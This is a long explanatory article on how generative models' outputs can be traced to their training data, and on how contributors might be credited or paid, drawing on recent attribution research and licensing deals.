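A text had hardly any influence unless the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer, so an author could lose credit because of word order. By that pattern, a web page that mentions the ferry to Orkney and then Scrabster would help to produce the sentence about the ferry, but a page that mentions Scrabster first would get almost no credit for it.

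Chang and colleagues checked whether the most influential passages are also the ones that state a fact. They gave their model about 5,400 facts to complete and compared TrackStar with BM25, an ordinary keyword search. BM25 had a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5 per cent of the facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But when they trained the model a little more on the passages each method found, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer over two and a half times as much as BM25's.

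Their examples help explain this. The model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, and the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. It guessed that a man called Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, probably inferring the city from his name, and the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. Other results were plainly noise, such as a podcast about comics returned for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

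The overlap between text that states a fact and text that influences the model's answer grew with model size and the amount of training, but it was still far from complete in the largest model tested, which had eight billion parameters. The people who expect credit for writing down a fact may therefore not be the people who influenced the answer, and a developer has to decide whom to credit.

### Forgetting the output

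Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, reverse the procedure. Unlearning each training picture in turn and checking what happens to the portrait would take 100,000 rounds of unlearning. They unlearn the portrait and check what happens to the training pictures, which takes one:

1. Copy the model and treat the generated portrait as if it had been in the training set.
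2. Adjust the copy so that its error on the portrait rises, with a penalty for changing parameters that matter to the rest of the data.
3. Measure the error on every training picture before and after.
4. Rank the pictures by how much their error has risen.

The influence formula gives a reason why unlearning the portrait can help trace the photographs behind it, even though the portrait came from them. The formula multiplies the gradient of the output, the inverse curvature and the gradient of the training example, and the product is the same in either order if the model's error on the portrait serves as $f$. For a very small amount of unlearning, forgetting the portrait therefore changes the model's error on a photograph by the same amount as forgetting the photograph changes its error on the portrait. Larger amounts go beyond the straight-line approximation, which may be an advantage, but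 the two effects may then differ. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, acknowledge that the procedure doesn't establish that a photograph caused the output. They rely on experiments in which the two effects correlate.

The MUCS version keeps training the copy on the original data while it unlearns the portrait, and stops when the copy is nearly as bad at denoising the portrait as an untrained network. It also measures the relative rise in error, since a rise of 0.1 matters more for a picture whose error was 0.1 than for one whose error was 0.5. It ignores the last 30 per cent of denoising, which mainly settles texture and small details. That makes sense for finding the pictures that influenced a composition, but a photographer whose work affected only the texture of the skin would get little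 credit.

Unlearning must be rerun for each output. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* avoids this by training a small additional network, TIDE, to imitate TID's rankings. TIDE converts each picture into a list of as few as 768 numbers and treats pictures with similar lists as influential for each other. It can find the top pictures for a portrait in milliseconds, less time than the model takes to generate the portrait. However, TIDE adds another layer of approximation, because the rankings it predicts are themselves based on estimates.

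### Looking for matches

Matching tools compare the output directly with the training data, without using the model. Zhao and colleagues turned the patch-based version of the ideal denoiser into such a tool. They add noise of various strengths to the generated picture, cut it into overlapping patches and compare each one with the patches of every training picture. They repeat the comparison on shrunken pictures to catch larger shapes. The tool then gives every training picture a score based on its best matches and maps which training pictures match which parts of the generated one.

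A map like that is easy to explain to a contributor, but it shows only resemblance. It can still be a decent guide to influence if the real network behaves much like the ideal denoiser.

For text, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that compares the replies of OLMo, a family of open language models, with their entire training data of 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In about four and a half seconds, the tool finds the longest passages of a reply that appear word for word in the data, keeps those made up of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

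In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that contained the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found them in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase from that story or from many other places. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the reply, or even as citations for it. When a phrase appears in more than ten documents, the tool picks ten at random, so whether a particular author appears on the list can depend on chance.

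Exact matching is also easy to defeat. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It still worked on very short snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. In longer ones, the changes broke the text into short fragments that occur in many programs, and the true source no longer ranked first. A text that blends many sources will also mostly produce matches to short, common fragments.

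### Marks in the training data

A contributor could also hide a faint pattern in all her pictures before anyone trains on them, and later look for it in the model's outputs. If the pattern appears there and nobody else uses it, it almost certainly came from her pictures, so it would be better evidence of a causal link than resemblance. But it would not show that the output would have been different without her, because a network might learn the pattern separately from the face.

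If 100,000 people each hide a different mark in their pictures, an AI-generated portrait that draws a little on all of them may not contain any one mark strongly enough to detect. Marks are more promising for a group that shares one, such as all the photographers at an agency. They can't help with pictures already circulating unmarked.

### Crediting the sources a model looks up

Some systems, such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, search for documents when a user asks a question and give them to the language model along with the question. The system can then list the exact documents it supplied next to the answer. Testing whether a document made a difference also takes little compute, because one can leave it out and run the model again without retraining.

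If someone asks where the Orkney ferry leaves from, a system that looks up sources can find a timetable and credit the ferry company for "Scrabster", but nobody gets credit for the rest of its answer. Even the credit for "Scrabster" may be undeserved if the model would have given the same answer without the timetable.

The sources named next to an answer aren't always ones the model used. Google's Gemini app has a feature that searches the web after the model has finished and highlights similar statements. Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't search Gemini's training data. They also mention experiments in which Khalifa and others trained language models to cite documents from the models' own training data. A developer would have to build that in during training, and such a citation is itself model output.

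### Who can run these methods

A contributor who wants to check a developer's figures needs different things for each method:

| Method | What one needs | What it produces | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Parameters and training data | A score for each training example | Estimated effect of a small change to the finished model |
| Unlearning the output | Parameters and training data | The rise in error on each example | A stand-in for that effect |
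| Patch matching | Training pictures | A score and a map for each picture | Resemblance |
| OLMoTrace | An index of the training text | Shared passages and their documents | Word-for-word resemblance |
| Hidden marks | Marked pictures and the model's outputs | The marks found in an output | Whether a mark passed through the model |
| Citing sources at generation | The system's record of its searches | A list of documents | What the model received, and with a second run, its effect |

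Most contributors have neither the parameters nor the training data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how well outsiders can compute attribution scores without the parameters, by training a substitute model on the same data and computing the scores on that. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general design as the original, even if it differed in size. It failed when the design was different, even when they also trained the substitute to imitate the original's answers. Outsiders would therefore struggle with a service like the music generator Suno, which lets people request songs but doesn't reveal how the model is built.

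They also found that untrained networks with random parameters gave somewhat useful scores. Using such networks would save outsiders a lot of computing. The finding suggests that gradient scores partly reflect how similarly a network of that design processes two examples, regardless of what the model has learned from them.

All their experiments assume that the outsider has the complete training set. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary isn't enough to compute a photograph's gradient. A contributor can supply her own photographs, but without the other 99,980 she can't train a substitute model or compare her scores with anyone else's.

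## How reliable the scores are for a single contributor

Suppose a developer tells the celebrity that her influence score for a particular portrait is practically zero. The method may have missed a real effect of her photographs, or the score may be right because the portrait would have looked the same without them. A better method could help only in the first case. To find out which explanation is correct, someone has to generate the portrait with a model that never trained on her photographs.

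### Removing one celebrity at a time

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, did this for thousands of people without training thousands of models. They replaced a diffusion model's single network with an ensemble, a set of networks that all denoise the same picture, and averaged their predictions at every step. Each network trains on a different selection of sources, where a source can be one picture or all the pictures by or of one person.

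With four networks, six sources can each have a different pair. A gets networks 1 and 2, B gets 1 and 3, C gets 1 and 4, D gets 2 and 3, E gets 2 and 4, and F gets 3 and 4. Switching off networks 1 and 2 removes A, because the other two never trained on A's pictures. Every other source still has at least one network. Most of the ensembles had 22 networks, which allow 705,432 combinations of eleven.

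Nothing of the removed source remains in the networks still running, so this part involves no estimate. But Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* that the remaining ensemble is smaller than one rebuilt without that source, and its size alone may make it produce a somewhat different picture. A change in the picture may therefore not be due to the missing source, but if the picture stays the same, that is good evidence that the source wasn't needed.

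Dai and Gifford built 23 ensembles for pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects, paintings and faces. The largest face ensembles used 162,770 photographs from CelebA, split by celebrity, so removing one of the 8,192 people removed about twenty photographs. The earlier experiment with two separate training sets couldn't test the effect of removing one person, because nearly every celebrity had photographs in both sets.

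For each generated picture $y$, they produced the versions $y_{-i}$ that the ensemble generates from the same noise without source $i$. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any single removal causes:

$$r(y) = \max_i \, |y - y_{-i}|$$

If the radius is small, no source made much difference on its own. If it is zero, the picture is unattributable in their sense, because each source can be shown to have been unnecessary on its own.

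The average radius fell as the training sets grew. In one example, removing any single source makes an imperceptible difference to a generated CelebA face. Extending the trend to 100 million training pictures gives a radius of about 7, which the researchers consider very hard to see. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest training set was about 600 times smaller. The trend was clearest in pixel-by-pixel comparisons, and the fall wasn't statistically significant on two of the four measures meant to reflect what people notice.

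A radius of exactly zero is almost impossible for ordinary pictures, because some pixel nearly always changes slightly. Dai and Gifford therefore trained another ensemble on about 60,000 handwritten digits in pure black and white, which they divided at random into 190 sources of roughly 316 digits each. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever source was removed. That is 0.4 per cent, but the test is strict, because a digit fails if one pixel changes in any of the 190 versions.

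They also checked whether the training picture most similar to an output had influenced it. The most influential source often looked like the output in ensembles trained on a few hundred pictures, but this connection mostly disappeared in larger ones. An ensemble trained on 8,192 digits generated some digits that closely matched a training digit, but removing that training digit made no visible difference to the output.

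To compare switching networks off with real retraining, researchers trained 385 models, one on a full set of 384 pictures and one without each picture. For each of 1,024 outputs, they listed the eight most similar training pictures and the eight whose removal changed the output most. The two lists shared at least one picture for 283 outputs with retraining and 272 with switching off, compared with about 159 by chance. With a faster linear estimate of the effect of switching networks off, the lists overlapped for 838 outputs. The estimate therefore looked much more convincing than the exact results, which is a good reason not to trust a score just because the top picture resembles the output.

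### How far the result extends

In August 2026 Dai and Gifford published a larger analysis, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They conclude that if a model had enough training data, leaving out any sample or creator often doesn't affect a generated picture. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reported that this was true of most images from models trained on large datasets. "Often" is safer than "most", because how many outputs count as unattributable depends on how large a change one is willing to ignore.

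The 2024 models were also small and generated pictures without a written request. If a user asks for a portrait of our celebrity by name, the model has to rely on pictures connected with that name, and removing them could easily change the result.

The other major limit is that the 2024 results come from removing only one source at a time. They are strong evidence that individuals are often dispensable, but not that groups are. With 22 networks, removing two sources leaves only five or six networks, and removing five would often leave none, so an ensemble of this kind can't show what would happen if all the celebrities with freckles were removed together.

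### A privacy guarantee limits individual credit

Developers can also make each person dispensable on purpose. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data has little effect on the result of a computation. A training method meets it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for every possible dataset, every person and every result,

$$P(\text{result with her data}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{result without her data})$$

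and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The usual way to achieve this is to limit the size of each person's gradient and add random noise to every adjustment of the parameters. (Developers often settle for a slightly weaker version, which allows a tiny probability of exceptions.)

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105, so including the celebrity's data can raise the probability of a given portrait by at most about 10.5 per cent, or lower it by at most about 9.5 per cent. If the model would produce the portrait once in a million attempts without her data, it would produce it at most about 1.105 times in a million with her data. The limit applies to everything people later generate with the model, because generation makes no further use of her data.

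A guarantee for each file is weaker than the same guarantee for each person when someone contributes more than one file. If the developer promises 0.1 for each photograph and the celebrity has twenty, her photographs together can change a probability by a factor of up to $e^2$, or about 7.4. The limit also grows with the size of a group. With a guarantee of 0.1 per person, ten people together can change a probability by a factor of up to 2.7, and a hundred people by a factor of up to about 22,000. The real effects may be far smaller.

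A developer therefore can't promise both strong privacy and payment for large individual effects on particular outputs. If a score implied that the celebrity's data had doubled the probability of a portrait, despite a privacy guarantee of 0.1 for all her data, either the score or the guarantee would be wrong. The developer could still pay everyone an equal share, since that doesn't require anyone to have had a noticeable effect.

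Few generative models have such a guarantee, and a weak one hardly limits credit. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is almost 3,000.

### What the standard test can show

Most models have neither an exact removal method nor a privacy guarantee, so contributors depend on estimates. Researchers usually check these with the linear datamodeling score, which they compute as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for instance a hundred different halves.
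2. Train a model on each subset and measure something about a chosen output, such as the model's error on it.
3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by measured result, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A perfect method gets 1 and a useless one about 0.

This is a sensible test of the scores as a whole, but a method can do well on it and still score individuals inaccurately. Suppose that only 1,000 smiling faces matter to a portrait. Half of them have an effect of 2 each and the other half have none, but the method gives all of them a score of 1. Its predictions for random halves of the data would still correlate at about 0.7 with the results, because it predicts that subsets with more smiling faces do better. But it would credit 500 people whose data had no effect and give the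 other 500 only half the credit they deserve.

Another common test removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) does this because of known limitations of the correlation test, and Zhao and colleagues do it for their patch-matching method. Both remove the top 1,000 training pictures for each of 60 generated images, then generate the images again from the same noise. In the patch-matching experiment, some of the new images were clearly distorted. This shows that the 1,000 pictures mattered as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular picture did.

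Testing individuals directly takes many training runs, because two runs on the same data differ by chance. If leaving the celebrity out shifts a measurement by a tenth of its usual variation between runs, detecting the shift reliably takes roughly 1,600 runs with her data and 1,600 without it. A shift of a hundredth takes about 157,000 of each.

*LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of 50 training texts on a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It trained one model on the full set of only 1,024 texts and 50 models that each lacked one of the 50, and did this 50 times, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

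*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a similar result for a small network trained on measurements of concrete. When one example was left out, the results were noisy and nearly the same whichever example was missing, so the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. A real effect appeared with a very large number of training runs. An effect that looks like zero in an ordinary test may be too small for that test to detect, but a contributor can't expect a developer to train a large model thousands of times to find it.

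### Texts that taught a model grammar and facts

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoided some of this difficulty by asking where a model had learned something specific. They chose four patterns of English grammar and a collection of facts. One pattern was reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself"), and one fact was that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The experiment went like this:

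1. Remove the sentences that contain the pattern or mention both parts of the fact. For facts, also remove sentences that mention just one part if its name is fairly rare.
2. Train one model on the full text and another on what remains. Keep the test questions that only the first model answers correctly.
3. Compute influence scores for those answers, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contain the pattern or fact.

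The models had the same design as GPT-2 and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature.

For the largest model trained on general text, the best method found the right kind of sentence 86 per cent of the time for phrases such as "there are few cars". For reflexive pronouns, its success rate was only 30 per cent, while a keyword search reached 100 per cent. The best result for facts was 35 per cent, or 26 per cent for a model trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, and gradient similarity was the weakest.

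Many of the other sentences were related to the answer. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". With facts, the connection was often looser. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one part of the fact and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text a lot of weight. TrackStar uses the same step to stop long, irrelevant passages from ranking highest, but it probably gives short texts an unfair advantage instead.

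Not every such sentence is an error. The Wikipedia model correctly gave about 660 of the facts that its training text covered well, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still gave about 400 of them correctly. Related text may explain some of those 400, and the filter may have missed a few sentences. For many facts, then, the people who wrote them down weren't necessary for the model's answer.

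The experiment confirms that the removed sentences, as a group, affected the remaining answers. It doesn't measure what any one sentence contributed, and each model was trained only once. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may pick out the wrong data and lead to unfair compensation. Serrà and colleagues, who develop attribution methods for images, wrote in 2026 that existing methods weren't reliable enough for real-world use.

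### Scores that change when training is repeated

A developer could train the same model twice on the same data and give the same contributor two very different scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits and then changed the order of just two training examples. One of them got a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

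Averaging over many runs makes a contributor's score more reliable, but it hides how much the effect varies from run to run. One photograph might always improve a model by 0.1 per cent, while another improves it by 1 per cent in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Their average effects are equal, but someone who trains a single model will usually gain more from the first, while someone who trains many and keeps the best will gain more from the second.

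Panda and colleagues treat influence as a statistical test. Their score measures how easily one could tell whether an example was in the training data, despite the random variation between training runs. At a score of 0.1, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect the example only about 6 per cent of the time. At 2.64, it would detect it about 84 per cent of the time. The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits how well any such test can perform. Repeating the training hundreds of times would take too much computation, so their method, f-INE, estimates the score from gradients collected during a single run.

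f-INE, which scores how much each training example influences a model's answers, was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The test added 50 examples biased against Joe Biden to a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and after training on the combined set the model gave more negative answers about him. The top 20 per cent of f-INE's influence ranking for those answers included more than 60 per cent of the biased examples, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, an established method. Across three training runs, f-INE's scores also varied 64 per cent less than LESS's, relative to their size.

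This is a clear improvement, but nearly four in ten biased examples were still outside the top fifth. The biased examples, which came from earlier research by others, shared a distinctive bias, so they should be easier to find than an ordinary contributor's work that resembles everyone else's.

### Following one training run

A contributor may care only about the training run that produced the one model the developer released. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined methods that follow a particular run from beginning to end in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* To measure an example's true effect, they repeated the run with everything in the same order but left that example out of one parameter update. They then compared the measured effects with the methods' predictions.

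They found that a large part of the error came from assuming the wrong training procedure. Existing methods assume that every adjustment is simply proportional to the gradient. Most modern models use AdamW, a procedure that also takes earlier gradients into account and scales the adjustment separately for each parameter. Deng and colleagues worked out a method that follows AdamW. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and measured effects, at the largest and smallest adjustments they tried (the learning rate sets their size):

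| Model | Large adjustments, old method | Large, new method | Small adjustments, old method | Small, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Image network, digits | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The new method was better every time, but its accuracy ranged from almost useless to quite good. Most of the remaining error came from treating curves as straight lines. This error builds up over the rest of the training run, so the scores are least accurate for examples used early. An author could get a less reliable score just because her book was used near the start.

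Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. In their tests, the estimates correlated with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89. A developer that published scores could include the estimated error next to each one, so contributors would at least know which scores to ignore.

Both language models had already completed their main training elsewhere, and the experiments covered only a short additional run. One adjustment is also a small part of most contributors' involvement. For example, each CelebA photograph in the face experiment was used in a thousand adjustments.

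### Contributors that nobody else can replace

Attribution works much better when the output depends on something that few others could have supplied. The clearest case is a memorised passage, because one can compare the words directly with the source. Even then, it helps to treat all copies of a book as one unit, because if the model trained on fifty copies of *Harry Potter*, removing any one of them may barely change the output, even though it depends on the book.

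Rare facts should be traceable for a similar reason. If only two web pages mention that the Orkney ferry leaves from Scrabster, a model trained without them would probably name another harbour. Removing two pages would not change the model's answer if thousands mentioned it. The fact also has to be hard to guess, because models sometimes get a fact right without having seen it stated.

Murata and colleagues tested distinctive characters and styles using models designed so that a source can be removed exactly. They started with SDXL, an existing image generator, and trained a small add-on for each of five invented characters and four virtual artists. A fixed rule sets the strength of each add-on for a given request. As with FlexOlmo's experts, deleting an add-on gives exactly the model they would have built without it.

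When the researchers removed the character named in a request, the model never drew that character again. Artists were easier to replace. Two artists painted each subject, such as mountains, and when one was removed, the model usually used the other's style. The researchers then added a near-duplicate of each of two characters. Each character disappeared from the pictures only when they removed both it and its near-duplicate.

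A distinctive style is traceable only if nobody else in the training data works in much the same way. A successful artist with many imitators might get a lower leave-one-out score than an obscure one with none. The experiment also covers only the nine add-ons, so it can't show what the people whose pictures were in SDXL's original training data contributed.

### Measuring a group

Researchers can often measure the combined effect of a group whose members have similar effects, even when they can't measure any one member's effect. For example, 100 speakers with the same accent might each shift a measurement by a hundredth of its standard deviation between runs. Detecting one speaker's effect would take about 157,000 runs with her data and as many without it. If the effects add up, all 100 speakers together shift the measurement by a full standard deviation, and about 16 runs of each kind are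 enough. The combined shift will be smaller if other speakers' data can replace theirs or if their effects point in different directions.

In *GUDA* (2026), Murata, Takida and colleagues measured such effects for artistic styles. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, on pictures in 60 styles, and then trained 16 further models that each lacked one style. For each of 320 generated pictures, they checked which missing style made the picture hardest for the model to explain. They compared this answer with cheaper estimates:

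- Unlearning a whole style picked the same top style for 45.6 per cent of the pictures.
- Visual similarity did so for 33.8 per cent.
- Unlearning the generated picture and adding up the resulting scores for each style did so for 4.7 per cent, slightly less than random guessing.

On a simpler task with ten kinds of objects and animals, unlearning the whole group was right for 72.7 per cent of the pictures, and the best method that added up individual scores was right for 71.6 per cent. Unlearning took two hours, adding up individual scores took about 35 hours, and training a new model without each group took more than 200 hours.

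Adding up individual scores can therefore work when groups are clearly distinct, but it can fail badly when they overlap. If the individual scores don't account for works that can replace each other, neither does their sum. Removing the group as a whole is better. Even so, the best low-compute method got the top style wrong for more than half of the pictures, so a group that wants a reliable answer should ask for retraining, at least on a small model.

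Scores for single outputs may already include a good deal of group influence. In all the music generators that Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, part of a recording's score was the same for every output, and another part was shared across a cluster of outputs.

Even when researchers know what a group contributed, measurement may not help them divide it among the members. With the twin characters, the picture needs one of the two, but either will do. Murata and colleagues found that the division can depend on how the developer combines the sources. They left the add-ons unchanged and altered only the rule that splits the weight between the two artists who cover a subject. The artists' average Shapley values were equal when the rule gave them equal weight, but most of the credit moved to the artist who fitted the request better when the rule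 favoured that artist. The developer can therefore decide how much credit each artist gets without changing anyone's training data.

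## Paying and naming contributors

A developer can pay people and publish their names even if it can't measure what most of them contributed to a model. By December 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee had backed payment for creators whose work trains AI. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) observes that this leaves open who should get the money and whether anyone has to ask them first. The committee's backing also leaves open how to divide the money.

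### Fees per work

The simplest deal is a fixed sum for each work. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per book to let an AI company train on it for three years, and the publisher would receive the same amount. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That money is compensation for downloading pirated copies, not for training, which the judge had already ruled to be fair use under American copyright law.

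A flat fee requires no measurement, and authors know in advance what they will get. But it pays the same for a book that a model has memorised almost completely as for one that left hardly a trace. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues add in *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) that such fees don't grow when the model's outputs start to earn more.

The fee may also never reach the person who made the work. Marginal Revolution's *Gans and Doctorow on AI Copyright* (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks the picture agency Getty Images wants payment for training but doesn't want to share it: "Getty hates paying photographers!" The remark is polemical, but the point is sound, because a licence fee goes to whoever holds the rights, and a photographer's share depends on an older contract that probably doesn't mention AI. The person in the photograph usually gets nothing.

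Companies have little reason to offer fees if they can train for free. Pasquale and Sun (2024) thought that leading AI firms were unlikely to compensate copyright owners voluntarily, and proposed a levy on AI providers. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) suggested a new legal right, the learnright, which would let creators license their work for AI training or refuse to. That would strengthen creators' bargaining position, but they and the AI companies would still have to agree on a price.

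### Shares in a pool

Alternatively, a developer can put part of its revenue into a pool and divide it among contributors. The music generator Suno has reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million, according to Zhang and colleagues. If it set aside 20 per cent, the pool would hold $60 million. An equal split would pay $600 each to 100,000 contributors, or $6 each to ten million. For a training set the size of CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion pictures, even a billion-dollar pool would pay less than eight cents a picture.

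Equal shares work well when contributors are interchangeable, but someone has to decide whether to count people or files. An equal share per person pays someone who contributed one blurred snapshot as much as a photographer who contributed 5,000 portraits, while a musician paid per file can earn more by cutting an album into thirty-second pieces.

Usage-based shares avoid some of this by following demand. Streaming services pay roughly in proportion to how often people play each song. Adobe trained its image generator Firefly on its own stock library and paid contributors a bonus based on how many pictures they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. These figures are reliable, but they measure customer demand for the original pictures. The recordings of the only Glaswegian in a speech dataset may get few plays even if the model learned the accent from them.

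The Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds across every order in which contributors could join, comes closer to measuring influence. Calculating it requires retraining the model repeatedly, as *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) notes in discussing a proposal to pay contributors this way. This is feasible for four record labels and a small model, because there are only 15 combinations of the labels' data to train on. With twenty labels there are more than a million. So exact Shapley values can be used to divide money among a handful of large rights holders, each of which then needs another rule for paying its musicians.

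### Licences that promise payment by influence

In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, introduced a licence for AI music companies. Licensees pay fees and a share of their revenue, and must use outside software that traces which songs influenced the outputs. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up, and the company Sureel provided the tracing. SOCAN, STIM's Canadian counterpart, is pursuing the same idea with the tracing company Musical AI. Figures for what songwriters have received under either arrangement are hard to find.

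Payment by use is further along for systems that look up sources before answering. These systems have a record of the articles they supplied. ProRata, which builds such an answer engine for news, offers publishers 50 per cent of its revenue and has a deal with an organisation that represents 99 per cent of the Danish news industry. Wührl and colleagues see the deal as a sign that a strong group of rights holders can get better terms, but note that it may not represent the interests of individual journalists.

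A songwriter whose music helped train a generator has no such record. Her royalty depends on a score, and whether that is good for her depends on how accurate the score is.

### How accurate a score must be to set a royalty

Zhang and colleagues worked out when a royalty based on attribution scores makes sense. They score whole catalogues, where a catalogue is all the works of one contributor or rights holder, treated as a single unit. Each creator receives

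$$\text{payment} = f + \rho\, \hat{a}\, \pi$$

where $f$ is a fixed fee, $\pi$ is the company's revenue, $\hat{a}$ is the measured score of the catalogue and $\rho$ is the royalty rate. They count scores from the creator's own average, so the fee covers an ordinary month and the royalty moves the payment up or down.

The measured score differs from the true contribution $a^*$, which is what retraining without the catalogue would reveal. They call the usefulness of the score its informativeness:

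$$I = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{a}, a^*)}{\text{Var}(\hat{a})}$$

The informativeness of a score, $I$, is the average rise in the true contribution when the measured score rises by 1. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a score that is pure noise. If the errors are random and unrelated to the true contribution, $I$ equals $S/(1+S)$, where the signal-to-noise ratio $S$ is the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the error.

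A higher royalty rate ties payment more closely to contribution, and this benefit grows in proportion to $\rho$. It also makes income less predictable, and that cost grows with $\rho^2$. Zhang and colleagues choose the rate that maximises

$$\rho\, C - \frac{\alpha}{2}\, \rho^2\, V$$

Here $C$ is the covariance between the revenue that the method attributes to the catalogue and the revenue it really brought in, $V$ is the variance of the attributed revenue, and $\alpha$ expresses how much the creator dislikes an unsteady income. Setting the slope to zero gives $\rho = C/(\alpha V)$. If revenue is unrelated to the scores, $C/V$ is just the informativeness, so

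$$\rho = \frac{I}{\alpha}$$

The royalty rate can't go below 0 or above 1. For the typical catalogue in the audio experiment, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05, which gives an informativeness of 0.05/1.05, or 0.048. Dividing that by a risk aversion of 2 gives a royalty rate of 2.4 per cent. Suppose a musician gets a fixed $500 a month, and one month the method attributes $1,000 more revenue than usual to her catalogue. She receives an extra $24. If the method measured her contribution perfectly, she would receive an extra $500.

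The rate depends heavily on the assumption that musicians have a risk aversion of 2. If it were 0.5, the same noisy score would justify a rate of 9.5 per cent. A musician with rent to pay may be more averse to risk than one with a comfortable pension, so the two shouldn't necessarily have the same contract.

A company that cares only about profit wouldn't follow this rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that it would choose a flat fee even if attribution were perfect, because it would have to pay musicians extra to accept an uncertain income. Royalties therefore depend on someone who values matching payment closely to contribution for its own sake, such as a regulator, an auditor or musicians with enough bargaining power to insist on it.

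### Twenty-two catalogues

To see how informative current scores are, Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Take 22 artists' catalogues of freely licensed music, with 475 tracks in all and between 10 and 50 tracks each.
2. Train Stable Audio Open, an existing music generator, further on all of them. Then do the same 22 more times from the same starting point, leaving out a different catalogue each time.
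3. Generate 200 pieces of music with the model trained on everything.
4. For each piece, measure how much worse each of the 22 other models is at predicting it. This is the true contribution of the missing catalogue.
5. Compare these results with the scores from two attribution methods, influence functions computed with EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models.

Leaving out a catalogue made the prediction worse in 97.6 per cent of the 4,400 cases, so there was usually something to detect. The methods were poor at measuring it:

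| | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Median scale of the scores (correct scale = 1) | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Catalogues whose scores moved in the wrong direction | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogues with more signal than noise | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The two methods ranked the catalogues about equally well, barely better than chance, but the sizes of their scores differed more than a thousandfold. If every score were too large by the same factor, the factor would cancel out when someone calculated each catalogue's share of a pool, but it varied from one catalogue to another and was sometimes negative. Two companies could therefore use respectable methods on the same model and pay the same musician very different amounts.

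Only one catalogue, with 31 classical tracks, had more signal than noise. Even for that artist, royalties beat a fixed fee only under D-TRAK and only at a risk aversion of 1 or less. At a risk aversion of 2, royalties did not beat a fixed fee for any catalogue under either D-TRAK or EK-FAC. The two methods also gave opposite signs to the scores of a 31-track classical artist, apparently the same one.

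A second experiment used TRAK and LoGra on a model that writes melodies and chords as symbols and was trained on songs by 100 artists. It also failed to measure any artist's contribution well enough for royalties. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio in the audio experiment would have to improve by a factor of 25 to 40 to close even half the gap between current scores and perfect ones.

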